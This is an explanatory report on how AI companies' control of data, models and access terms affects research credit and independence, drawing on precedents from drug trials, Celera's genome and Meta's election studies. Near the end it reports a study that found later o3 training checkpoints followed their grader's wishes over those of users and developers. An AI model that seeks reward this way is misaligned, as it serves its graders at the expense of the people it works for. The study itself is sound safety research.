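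The dates make this route possible but don't show that it happened. OpenAI began training the new model 13 days after the pair proved their Euler result. Buckmaster responded that OpenAI was "openly admitting" to using training data from after the proof, and asked whether it was ethical to use customers' data to try to scoop them. But OpenAI only said when the training took place, and a model that starts training in late August could learn entirely from data collected in the spring. Older data might still have included the pair's early ideas, because they had been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project.

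Finding the sessions in the training data would not settle the matter either, because they might have made no difference. The best test would be to train the same model without them and see whether it still solved the problem. Only OpenAI could do this, and it would be extremely expensive. A cheaper but less conclusive test would be to give the problem to an earlier model whose training data ended before the pair began. If that model found a similar proof, the drafts were probably not needed.

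### What the proofs and drafts can show

Outsiders can at least compare the two proofs. OpenAI says they "differ significantly", and the Euler results are about different problems. But Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He denied using the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt OpenAI's models.

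Alpöge started reading OpenAI's proof on the day it came out. He wrote that so far it looked more like an unpublished proof by him and Buckmaster than like their published Euler proof. If that is right, the resemblance matters more, because OpenAI could not have got the unpublished proof from the pair's papers. But this was a first impression in a post full of jokes, and both sides had started from the same published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. A shared mistake, or a shared arbitrary choice found in no other paper, would be much better evidence than a shared strategy.

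Dated drafts can show what the pair knew on a given day, which is enough to establish that they had an idea first, but not that anyone copied it. OpenAI's possession of the drafts might help the researchers, because the company presumably has its own dated record of what they put into Codex. If OpenAI wanted to dispute their priority, it would have to explain that record.

TNW lists several pieces of missing information, including which products and plans Buckmaster and Alpöge used, whether OpenAI's rules made their data eligible for training, and the logs of OpenAI's agents. Buckmaster and Alpöge should be able to publish their plans and privacy settings easily. If those settings excluded all their sessions from training, OpenAI would have to explain why it still could not rule out this route.

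TNW noted in September that no independent process had tested the competing accounts. By early December, neither side appeared to have announced an inquiry or a settlement.

### Thom's question about his ChatGPT sessions

Andreas Thom's work with Gábor Kun was essential to OpenAI's August proof that non-sofic groups exist. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups* (Thom, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, he says that he and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing extensions of this work with ChatGPT. Most people in the field had thought other approaches were more promising, so he wondered why OpenAI's model had used his.

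When Thom wrote to OpenAI in August, he asked whether his conversations with ChatGPT had been part of the training data and whether the model could access them while it was working. Mark Sellke of OpenAI replied in one sentence: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." Thom let the matter rest until September, when he saw that OpenAI had given a more qualified answer about Buckmaster and Alpöge. He now calls Sellke's answer materially misleading.

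Thom's complaint about the answer is stronger than his reason for suspicion. As he says, his techniques were public, so a model could have learned them from his papers. An unpopular approach may also be a good one for a model to try, because it can test many approaches without risking years on the wrong one. But it is hard to see how OpenAI could rule out training in his case and not in Buckmaster's. It might have checked Thom's account, in which case it could have told him what it found. Otherwise, Sellke may have been answering only the question about access. Notebookcheck reported on 10 September that OpenAI had not publicly addressed Thom's posts.

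Thom wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial: the privacy settings that applied to his account, the datasets and model versions involved, and what it means by de-identified data. The last item is particularly important for credit. Removing the name from a medical record protects the patient and may leave the record just as useful to researchers, but removing the name from a new mathematical idea leaves the idea without the information anyone would need to credit its author.

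### What OpenAI's terms allow

OpenAI may train on what people put into personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, according to Popular AI. By default, it does not train on data from its business products or API. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* presents the opt-out as a way to give users control over their data.

Thom switched off training on 29 June, a month before OpenAI announced its proof, but he points out that the setting applies only to the future. He can't learn from it what happened to his earlier conversations, or to data that OpenAI had already selected from them. Users also can't verify that OpenAI follows the setting. *your data never left your computer* (2026) makes a similar point about Buckmaster, who had to ask the company what it had done with his drafts and had little evidence beyond its answer.

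If Thom opts out but his colleague does not, his ideas can still enter the training data through the colleague's account. A research group that wants to keep its drafts out would need everyone to use a business account or the API, or to opt out before the project begins. Running an open-weight model on the group's own computer would avoid the problem. An author using a personal account with the default settings would also struggle to meet Elsevier's requirement about training on unpublished material.

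Users who don't opt out of training may have agreed by contract to let OpenAI's model learn from them, but that doesn't settle who deserves credit. A journal gives a referee permission to read an unpublished paper, but people would still object if the referee used its main idea to publish first. Thom argues that it would be "ethically indefensible" for a provider to improve a model with users' unpublished research and then race them to publication without informed consent, disclosure or credit.

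The comparison with a referee is imperfect, because a referee knows whose paper they have read, while OpenAI's researchers might not know that a user's draft had influenced their model. But they are still obliged to find out. A careful author can search the literature for published papers a model may have drawn on, but only the provider can search its users' private sessions. Researchers currently have to decide mostly on trust whether they can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished discoveries, which Axios described as the underlying question.

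### Two proofs from the same public model

Two groups can also reach the same result at almost the same time without either seeing the other's work. The two cryptography papers submitted about three hours apart are an example, and Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* explains how they came about.

The papers concern *unclonable encryption*, which uses the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. It is meant to stop someone who intercepts an encrypted message from splitting it into two versions that both reveal the message once the key is known. Earlier methods were either inefficient or depended on unproven assumptions. Both papers gave an efficient method that needs no such assumptions.

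Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had heard the same talk about this problem earlier that month. Both groups then used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan let it work for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it where necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, used a system built at Sahai's university that helps models propose solutions and criticise them. Both papers credited the model with the core ideas.

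Neither group knew about the other until Yao-Ting Lin, a doctoral student of Ananth's and a friend of Ragavan's, heard about both proofs on the same day. He put them in touch before either paper was public.

A three-hour gap is far too short to show who deserves more credit. If the model supplied the main ideas to both groups, the earlier submission mostly shows who finished checking and writing first. The question came from a talk that both groups had heard, and the model's first construction was not new either. Shortly before posting the paper, Ananth remembered seeing the construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent, of the University of Ottawa, and her collaborators had published essentially the same one earlier that year, and the new papers added a proof that it had the stronger security property.

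This should make people more cautious about the Navier–Stokes case. If two groups can use the same talk, literature and model to reach the same result within two weeks, similar proofs at similar times are only weak evidence that anybody used private drafts. In another coincidence, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and two colleagues announced their own result on the Euler equations without a force, by a different method, within three hours of Buckmaster's announcement. Tao noted that they had not yet rigorously shown that their solution was stable.

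But the cryptographers were in much more equal positions. They could all use the same model, and neither group had special access to the other's work, so they could treat the overlap as an ordinary coincidence and talk about combining their papers. Buckmaster and Alpöge could not use the OpenAI model that produced the Navier–Stokes result before they did, and OpenAI had their drafts. OpenAI says it also offered a joint announcement, but Buckmaster would have had to agree without knowing whether his work had helped to train the model.

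## What other fields required when companies held the data or materials

Researchers in other fields depended on companies long before AI. Drug companies owned trial data, a genomics company owned a human genome sequence, laboratories owned cell lines, and Meta owns the records of what people do on Facebook. Each field responded with rules or safeguards, and there is some evidence of how well they worked.

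### Drug companies and the 2001 statement

By 2000, pharmaceutical companies no longer needed universities to test their drugs. In the United States that year, commercial firms that run trials for a fee received 60% of the industry's research grants, and academic researchers received 40%. Drug companies could therefore dictate terms to academics. Some investigators had little say in a trial's design and never saw the raw data, and a company might suppress results that were unfavorable to its product. Investigators accepted this because they knew the company would otherwise find someone else.

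In September 2001, the editors of 11 medical journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Lancet* and *JAMA*, responded with a joint statement, ICMJE's *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. They would refuse any paper from a study in which the sponsor (usually the company paying for it) had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They wanted research contracts to give investigators:

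- a substantial say in the design of the trial;
- access to the raw data;
- responsibility for analysing and interpreting the data;
- the right to publish.

The sponsor could still review a manuscript for a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, to file patents. Authors had to disclose their own roles and the sponsor's. Many of the editors also planned to ask the responsible author to sign a statement that they had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish.

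The formal rules that came with the statement were weaker. The editors wrote that they "will not review or publish" papers from such studies, but under the rules an editor "may choose not to consider" a paper if the sponsor has asserted control over publication.

Today, ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. Papers should explain the sponsor's role and how much access the authors had to the data, including whether they still have it. Journals may ask to see the agreements in confidence. Under the data access section added to ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* in January 2026, when academics collaborate with people outside academia, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in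 the analysis.

### How well trials have followed the rules

Researchers at Duke University surveyed 108 American medical schools within a few months of the 2001 statement. At the typical school, only 1% of agreements guaranteed authors access to all the data from a trial run at several hospitals, according to Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence*. The schools had hardly had time to change their contracts, so the survey is better evidence of how bad the contracts were before the statement than of whether the statement worked.

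The best evidence on publication rights comes from comparing papers with the trial protocols. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, read 647 protocols that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned an agreement about publication, 86% gave the company the right to disapprove or at least review papers. The wording was often too vague to tell which. The 2001 statement allowed a short review, so some of these agreements may have been acceptable.

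The poor disclosure of these rights is more worrying. Kasenda and colleagues found published papers for 240 of the trials in which the company had such a right, and 177 of those papers didn't mention it. Another 18 suggested that there were no restrictions. Readers had no way to discover this, and the researchers could do so only because the ethics committees had kept the protocols.

There were some signs of improvement. In an earlier Danish study of trials from the mid-1990s, no paper reported the company's rights over publication. By 2004, about 85% of the 107 American medical schools in another survey said they would not approve contracts that let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. The 2001 statement may have helped universities refuse such terms, but nobody had asked the schools the same question before the statement.

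Academics' access to data remained patchy. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined 200 trials funded entirely by companies. According to the published papers, academics helped to analyse the data in only 40% of the trials, and company employees in 73%. In 144 papers, at least some academic authors declared access to the data, but only nine of these papers specified what kind of data, and only two of the nine mentioned raw data.

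The researchers then wrote to the lead academic author of each trial, and 80 replied. Of these, 79% said they had access to the whole dataset. But in five of the 73 trials where the researchers could compare the paper with the lead author's reply, the paper claimed access that the lead author denied having. Another author had seen all the data "but did not have access to the database", and relied on the company to run any analysis the academics wanted. Seventeen authors described work by the company or its contractors that the paper had left out or had not credited to anyone by name.

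Few of them were unhappy, however. Only three said the company had delayed publication, and 84% were still working with it or would do so again. This isn't conclusive, because academics with worse experiences might have been less or more willing to reply. But it suggests that companies suppressing papers is a less common problem than academics signing papers about data that only the company has analysed.

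This was still common a few years later. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) found that industry analysts alone analysed 37% of the influential trials that companies paid for entirely. ICMJE's 2026 rule seems aimed at trials like these, but it is too new to know whether it works.

Since July 2018, ICMJE has also required trial papers to state whether the authors will share the participants' data, but it doesn't require them to share it. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) checked 487 papers in three leading journals. In 334 of them, the authors promised to share data, but only two datasets were publicly available, both from the same trial. Of the 334 papers, 89 promised data through a repository, but the study could find it for only 17. In about half of the missing cases,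 the authors had said they would wait for an embargo to end or for regulators to approve the product.

Researchers who ask drug companies for trial data often receive it. *Audit of Data Sharing by Pharmaceutical Companies for Anticancer Medicines* found that outsiders could request data from 45% of 304 trials behind new cancer drugs. *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* reports that researchers requested data from 91 eligible cancer trials and received it for 70. Access is far from universal, but it is much greater than anyone outside a drug company could have expected in 2001.

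### Celera's human genome

In February 2001, *Science* published a draft of the human genome by Celera Genomics, a company that sold subscriptions to its genetic databases. The publicly funded Human Genome Project published its own draft in *Nature* the same week. Journals normally required geneticists to put a new sequence in a public database such as GenBank before publication, and the public project had done so. *Science* made an exception for Celera and let the company keep its sequence on its own website.

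Academics could search the sequence for free and download up to a million letters of DNA a week, as long as they did not pass them on. Downloading the whole genome at that rate would have taken more than 50 years. Academics could get more if their institution signed an agreement not to redistribute the data. Companies faced stricter terms.

Many geneticists objected. Someone studying one gene could look it up and check it, but people who built databases could not combine Celera's sequence with others and publish the result, which was an important part of work in the field. Critics also thought Celera was getting credit for a scientific publication while keeping the commercial advantage of secrecy. *Science* argued that researchers were better off with restricted access than with none. This was probably true for that sequence, but the exception also made it easier for the next company to ask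 for the same terms. In 2002, *Science* published a draft rice genome from the agricultural company Syngenta on similar terms.

The dispute helped prompt a study by the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science. Its 2003 report, *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials*, described publication as an exchange in which authors get credit and in return must provide whatever other scientists need to verify the paper's main claims and build on them. If the field has a public repository, the data should be there by the time the paper comes out. The same obligation applies to scientists in companies and in universities. On this view, Celera was free to keep its sequence secret, but then it shouldn't have received the credit that comes with publishing a scientific paper.

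Celera put its human sequence in GenBank in 2005. The principle may have had little to do with this, since the public project had by then finished a better sequence and Celera was giving up its subscription business. While the restrictions lasted, they do seem to have held back work on Celera's genes. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that the public project had sequenced first, and found that Celera's control reduced later research and product development on its genes by about 20–30%, even though the public project caught up within about two years.

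### Co-authorship in return for a cell line

Biologists often need physical materials from each other, such as antibodies, engineered mice, or cell lines (cells that keep growing in the laboratory). The owner usually asks for a *material transfer agreement*, a contract that governs what the recipient may do with the materials. A company may want to review papers or own any inventions that result from the research. Some owners, including academics, want their name on the paper instead.

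Supplying a material does not meet ICMJE's criteria for authorship. The National Research Council's committee thought that once someone has published a paper that depends on a material, they should not require co-authorship or collaboration in return for sharing it. In 1995, the US National Institutes of Health published a standard agreement for transfers between universities and other non-profit institutions that handles credit sensibly. The recipient must acknowledge the source of the material in any paper, and the agreement cannot be used to prevent or delay publication.

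These principles have been hard to enforce because the owner can ignore a request. In a survey of American academic geneticists published in 2002, 47% of those who had asked other academics for data or materials behind a published paper had failed to get them at least once in the previous three years. The most common reason geneticists gave for refusing was the effort involved. The survey came out before the 2003 report, so it can't show whether the report helped, but it does show that academics also withheld data and materials.

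Something similar happens with data. Danchev and colleagues found nine papers in which trial data was promised only to collaborators. ICMJE is more sympathetic to this than the 2003 committee was, and encourages people who reuse trial data to seek to collaborate with those who collected it. This is sensible, because the people who collected a dataset usually know what is wrong with it. If they join the new study and do some of the work, they should be authors. But if authorship is a condition of getting the data, readers can't tell from the author list who did the work.

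### Meta and the 2020 election

In 2020, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began a joint project on how the two platforms affected that year's US election. They planned experiments that would have been very difficult without Meta, such as changing how Facebook ranked posts for some users and surveying them about their politics. The project had some unusually careful safeguards:

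- Meta paid for the research, but the outside academics took no money from it.
- The academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the wording of the papers, and an academic was always the lead author.
- The researchers registered their plans in advance.
- Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds, but its executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication.
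- Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project and reported on it publicly. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and did 41 interviews.

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Wagner wrote in *Science* that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but the project was not a model for future collaborations because it had "independence by permission from Meta". He explained his reasoning in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

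The academics never had the raw data. They could check the code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. Academics often get raw data from social media companies by becoming temporary employees, but these academics had refused to join Meta's payroll in order to stay independent, which left their analysis dependent on Meta. Wagner also pointed out that researchers in many other countries couldn't afford years of unpaid work, so even this safeguard would be hard to copy.

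Meta also limited the questions academics could study. It refused to let some of them invent new Facebook features and test whether these reduced polarisation. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. Meta declined to give one team data on who followed whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, since another team on the project had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

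Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show the smallest effects, and recommended finishing the papers on them first. An innocent explanation is that these experiments were also the quickest to analyse. But, as Wagner said in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, it was possible to suspect that Meta wanted the first headlines to be about how little harm its platforms did, as many of the headlines were.

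Meta's public statements made matters worse. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout", which is hard to believe because they could not run their own analyses. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger counted 18 uses of the word "independent" in Meta's press release. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, cited the papers as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner thought the journal was right.

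In 2024, other researchers pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's algorithm to limit misinformation around the election while one of the experiments was running. For part of the time, the experiment had therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusual version of the algorithm. The safeguards had not prevented this, and researchers who use closed AI models face the same problem when a provider updates a model during a study.

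Collaborations like this one remain rare, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). It comes from CSMaP, the New York University centre of Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the academics in the collaboration. Some researchers now run experiments that don't need a company's permission. Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* describes a study that used a browser extension to reorder posts on X and found that their order affected polarisation. X had no say in which changes the researchers tested. The result doesn't refute the Meta studies, which tested different changes on different platforms.

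### What would work for AI models

The rules about contracts would transfer easily. A mathematician who gets early access to a model could insist on the right to publish, while allowing the provider a fixed period to review the paper. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, asks authors to report support such as free drugs as well as money. Free use of a model is much the same kind of support, so authors could disclose it too.

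A good disclosure can be brief. *Comparison of the efficacy and safety of acetaminophen versus NSAIDs* names the company that funded the trial and states that the company had no control over the data collection, analysis or writing, that the academics could access the data, and that an independent academic statistician did the analysis. With a few changes, this would suit a paper about an AI model. But the trial studies show the risk of relying on such statements alone. Ethics committees had copies of the protocols, so researchers could catch false statements years later. A mathematician's agreement with OpenAI would not normally go to an ethics committee, so journals would need to ask for a copy.

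Journals also have less power over AI companies than they had over drug companies. A paper in a leading medical journal helps sell a drug, so the editors' threat to refuse papers was serious. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts itself, without waiting for any journal. Strict rules would therefore mostly affect outside researchers, who need publications for their careers. The rules might still help those researchers negotiate, since a provider that wants an independent academic's name on a paper would have to accept terms that a journal allows.

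The prompts, replies and failed attempts from a model's work are ordinary files that can be deposited like trial data, and an outside co-author could examine all of them before signing the paper. The 2003 principle sensibly ties what authors should share to what they claim. A proof is enough to support a theorem, but a claim that a model found it without human help requires those files, and a claim about how the model generally behaves requires the model itself.

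That last requirement is the hardest to meet. A drug company can deposit its trial data and still have a patent on the drug, but a provider that deposits a model's weights gives away its product, and may also worry about misuse. Celera is the closest precedent, because its data was also its product, and it released the sequence only when it was giving up selling it. Providers could likewise release the weights of models they have retired, or give them to an independent archive that would run them for anyone checking a published result. This would come too late for reviewers, but it would help researchers repeat a study after the provider has stopped offering the model.

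An independent observer may be the most practical safeguard when a model is unreleased. An observer like Wagner at OpenAI in September 2026 could have reported when staff chose each version of the Navier–Stokes problem and what they told the agents. But Wagner could not discover what Meta's researchers knew and did not mention. An observer at an AI company would therefore need permission to search its logs as well as attend its meetings.

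## Does access on a company's terms compromise the research?

An observer could enter an AI company only on terms the company accepts, and the same is true of most people who study closed models. Some researchers get a model for free, some get it before release, and a few examine versions that customers never see. The company chooses these researchers and can usually withdraw their access. This could affect which studies get done and what researchers are willing to publish about a company whose help they will want again, though it doesn't make their findings wrong.

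### What providers offer

OpenAI and Anthropic run several programmes for outside researchers:

- **Free credits:** OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 of API credits, which expire after a year and work only with public models. Anthropic has a programme for safety and alignment research, which in May 2025 also excluded unreleased models. Its AI for Science Program gives credits for scientific projects, with a focus on what Anthropic calls biology and life sciences applications.
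- **Free subscriptions:** under the November 2026 terms in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, an approved academic gets three subscriptions for up to a year, one of them for personal use and two for collaborators. The programme also includes training and hands-on support, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.
- **Early access:** in December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for API access to forthcoming models, including o3-mini.
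- **Fewer safeguards:** OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers vetted institutions a less restricted version of its services, because the standard safeguards can get in the way of legitimate biology.
- **Usage data:** OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange lets outside economists propose projects that use data on how people use its products.

The risk of bias probably depends more on how hard a company's gift would be to replace than on what it cost. A thousand dollars of credits is unlikely to buy a favourable paper from anyone. Early access is worth more, because a researcher who gets a model first can publish about it first. Usage data may be worth more still to an economist who can't get it anywhere else. Authors should declare all of these as competing interests.

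### What they ask for in return

Under the official rules of Anthropic's AI for Science Program, updated in August 2026, Anthropic picks the winners at its sole discretion, after an assessment that includes a biosecurity check, and can cancel the programme at any time. Winners must take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic may study the transcripts. They also let Anthropic use their names, photographs and voices in advertising worldwide, forever and without payment, except where the law prohibits this. If a biologist appears in an advertisement for Claude, most readers of that biologist's next paper about Claude would want to know, even if the credits ran out years ago.

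Another clause affects priority. Applicants acknowledge that Anthropic may have developed material similar or identical to their application, and they waive any claims resulting from the similarity. This is understandable, since a company that reads many proposals will sometimes already be working on the same idea. But an applicant who describes an unpublished idea and later sees Anthropic announce it will have given up any legal claim. They could still ask for scientific credit, which doesn't depend on a contract, but like Buckmaster and Thom, they would have trouble finding out what happened.

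OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) were shorter. Researchers could use the forthcoming models only for safety research, could not share their access, and could not train any model on the outputs. OpenAI could read their prompts and the replies to enforce these rules, and could withdraw features without notice. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, still offer early-access services "as-is", with no promise that they will stay available. So a researcher could lose the model halfway through an experiment without having done anything wrong.

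Neither the AI for Science rules nor the early access terms give the company a right to review papers before publication, which compares well with the drug trials of the early 2000s. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on the weaknesses of its models, but says that for publications about security or misuse, it "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users". It doesn't explain what those actions are, so a security researcher might reasonably wonder whether they include closing the researcher's account.

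### Research that the terms forbid

Paying customers have to accept conditions too. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. Anthropic had the most extensive restrictions, followed by OpenAI, while Google's and DeepSeek's were broad and vague. Several of them could affect ordinary academic work:

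- OpenAI required its approval for national security or intelligence uses, but the researchers found no direct way to ask for it. This could be a problem for a university team with military funding.
- Anthropic prohibited systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A political scientist who wants to sort posts into angry and calm might therefore be breaking the rules.
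- OpenAI prohibited classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which is what a lot of computational social science does.
- Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restricted impersonating humans. Psychologists who compare people's reactions to humans and chatbots often need participants not to know which one they are talking to.

Davidson and colleagues also conclude that the terms would prohibit independent attempts to break a model's safeguards, which is how researchers find out whether the safeguards work.

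Some of these clauses are narrower than the study's discussion suggests. OpenAI's ban on inferring emotions applied to workplaces and schools, and Anthropic's clause on manipulative techniques was about products and services, so a lawyer might well decide that a laboratory experiment is fine. But most researchers don't have a lawyer. If the wording makes them nervous, they can choose another topic, and nobody will hear about the study they didn't do. Davidson and colleagues did not interview researchers, so they can't say how often this happens. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, if it has ethical oversight. This seems worthwhile, since the companies would lose little by permitting research they never meant to ban.

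The bans on competition are clearly deliberate. OpenAI's *Business terms* prohibit customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with its products, and from trying to discover how its systems work internally. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* similarly prohibit reverse engineering and training competing models. These conditions are reasonable for a business to want, but they are awkward for science because the people most likely to be affected by them are building the open models that critics of closed models want everyone else to use.

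### How honest papers can add up to a misleading literature

Conditions like these can bias a field even if every paper in it is accurate, for example by influencing which projects go ahead. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, reviewers check whether a proposal fits the programme's research priorities. Those priorities include misuse, bias and unpredictable behaviour, so OpenAI also supports research that could be critical of its models. Its free subscriptions are more one-sided. They are limited to biology, chemistry, computer science, earth science, engineering, mathematics and physics, which leaves out psychology, economics and sociology. Most of the subscriptions will therefore go to people who want to make discoveries with ChatGPT, and few to people who study its effects on users.

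Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers' access arrangements and interviewed outside researchers. They describe the developers as gatekeepers who can favour research that matches their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. This explains how the bias could arise but doesn't show how large it is.

Researchers may also hesitate to criticise a company even if it never threatens them. A graduate student whose thesis depends on early access knows that the company can withdraw it, and may soften a criticism or leave the worst example for a later paper. Companies can also close the accounts of people who test safeguards, and Harrington and Vermeulen found that few of the six companies had adequate procedures for appeals. OpenAI does let researchers appeal suspensions they think were mistakes.

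Poor results can also go unpublished. Suppose 100 teams get free credits to find out whether a model helps with their work, and it helps 50 of them. If 80% of those teams write a paper but only 40% of the others do, there will be 40 favourable papers and 20 unfavourable ones. A reader will conclude that the model helps two teams out of three, when it really helps half. All 60 papers could be honest and declare the free credits, but the declarations would not reveal that 40 teams published nothing. The company could easily fix this by publishing a list of every project to which it gave credits, so that readers could count the projects that published no results.

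Scientists have always been reluctant to write up failures, even when no company is involved. But a researcher who paid for a model at least wants to know whether it was worth the money. One who got it free may just stop using it if it doesn't work.

### What researchers have measured

Some evidence from social media research links industry ties to a different choice of topics. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a January 2026 preprint by Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, used public records to look for ties between companies and researchers who had published in leading journals. About half of the papers had such a tie, in the form of earlier funding, collaboration or employment. Papers with ties were less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features, such as how posts are ranked, and got more attention from other academics, policymakers and the news.

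This is roughly what you would expect if companies steered research away from their products' design, but it doesn't prove that they did. Companies may prefer to work with people who already study the behaviour of individual users. A tie may also make a paper better, for example by giving researchers better data, which could explain the attention. To separate these explanations, a study would have to compare similar researchers before and after they formed a tie, or use a programme that handed out access by lottery. OpenAI could run such a lottery among applicants it considers equally good, and would learn something about its own influence.

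In AI research, the clearest evidence is about what happens when researchers don't get access. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on interviews with AI researchers and an analysis of the kinds of access that published papers had relied on. Access strongly influenced what people chose to study. Some dropped projects about behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, because they couldn't get access to suitable models. Others could run an experiment but couldn't explain the result, because they didn't know how the company had built or trained the model.

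These interviews are from 2023, and open-weight models have improved a lot since then. But the interviews show that refusing a company's terms can bias the research too. If all independent researchers used only models they could download, everything we knew about the most capable models would come from the companies selling them.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

The best-known case of a hidden condition in AI research concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 to test AI models. Mathematicians wrote original problems for it, and Epoch kept most of them secret so that no model could be trained on the answers.

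On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. On the same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know OpenAI was involved.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it hadn't done so systematically or named the company. OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, which it had verbally agreed not to train on, but Epoch held back a set for its own tests.

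The mathematicians have the stronger complaint. They sold their work to an organisation they believed was measuring AI companies from the outside, and one of those companies turned out to have a head start. Some of the mathematicians might have agreed anyway, but they should have had the choice. Besiroglu accepted this and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

It is less clear that the score was misleading. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a company can benefit from owning a test without training on it. Its staff can see which kinds of problem come up and look for similar practice material, or run several versions of a model and announce the one that does best. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. The released model was different from the one in December, OpenAI may have used much more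 computing, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. The company's access to the problems was another possible explanation for the December score, and readers at the time didn't know to consider it.

Hard mathematics problems are expensive to write, and funding a benchmark is a good use of OpenAI's money. If Epoch's paper had named the funder in November and explained who could see the problems, there would have been little scandal. The secrecy clause caused most of the harm, and it hurt OpenAI too, because people distrusted a score that may have been fair.

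### Safety research that needs the company's help

Independent researchers cannot study some questions about AI safety without access on a company's terms. One is whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, teaches it to please whoever grades them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, investigated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader.

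A customer could not have done this experiment, because customers get only the finished model. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, give a good account of who did what in their contribution statement. Højmark ran the main experiments, Alexander Meinke had the idea for the research and supervised it, and Jenny Nitishinskaya led the work on OpenAI's side and did most of the training. Nitishinskaya clearly deserves authorship. The statement also shows that an employee of the company under study carried out an essential step, which outsiders can't repeat without OpenAI's permission. A contribution statement doesn't show whether OpenAI had to approve the paper.

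The result was unflattering to OpenAI, since it suggests that more training can make a model prioritize its grader over its users. That is some evidence against the idea that companies allow only flattering research, but it isn't very strong, because we don't know how many similar proposals OpenAI has turned down.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, is more explicit about its terms. In the autumn of 2026 it published two reviews of the risk report that Anthropic had issued in August, on different conditions:

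- **October:** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of their review or to veto it altogether. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to its comments but kept all its conclusions.
- **November:** for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. It could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing.

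METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. So METR would risk little money by annoying Anthropic, but it could lose a great deal of access.

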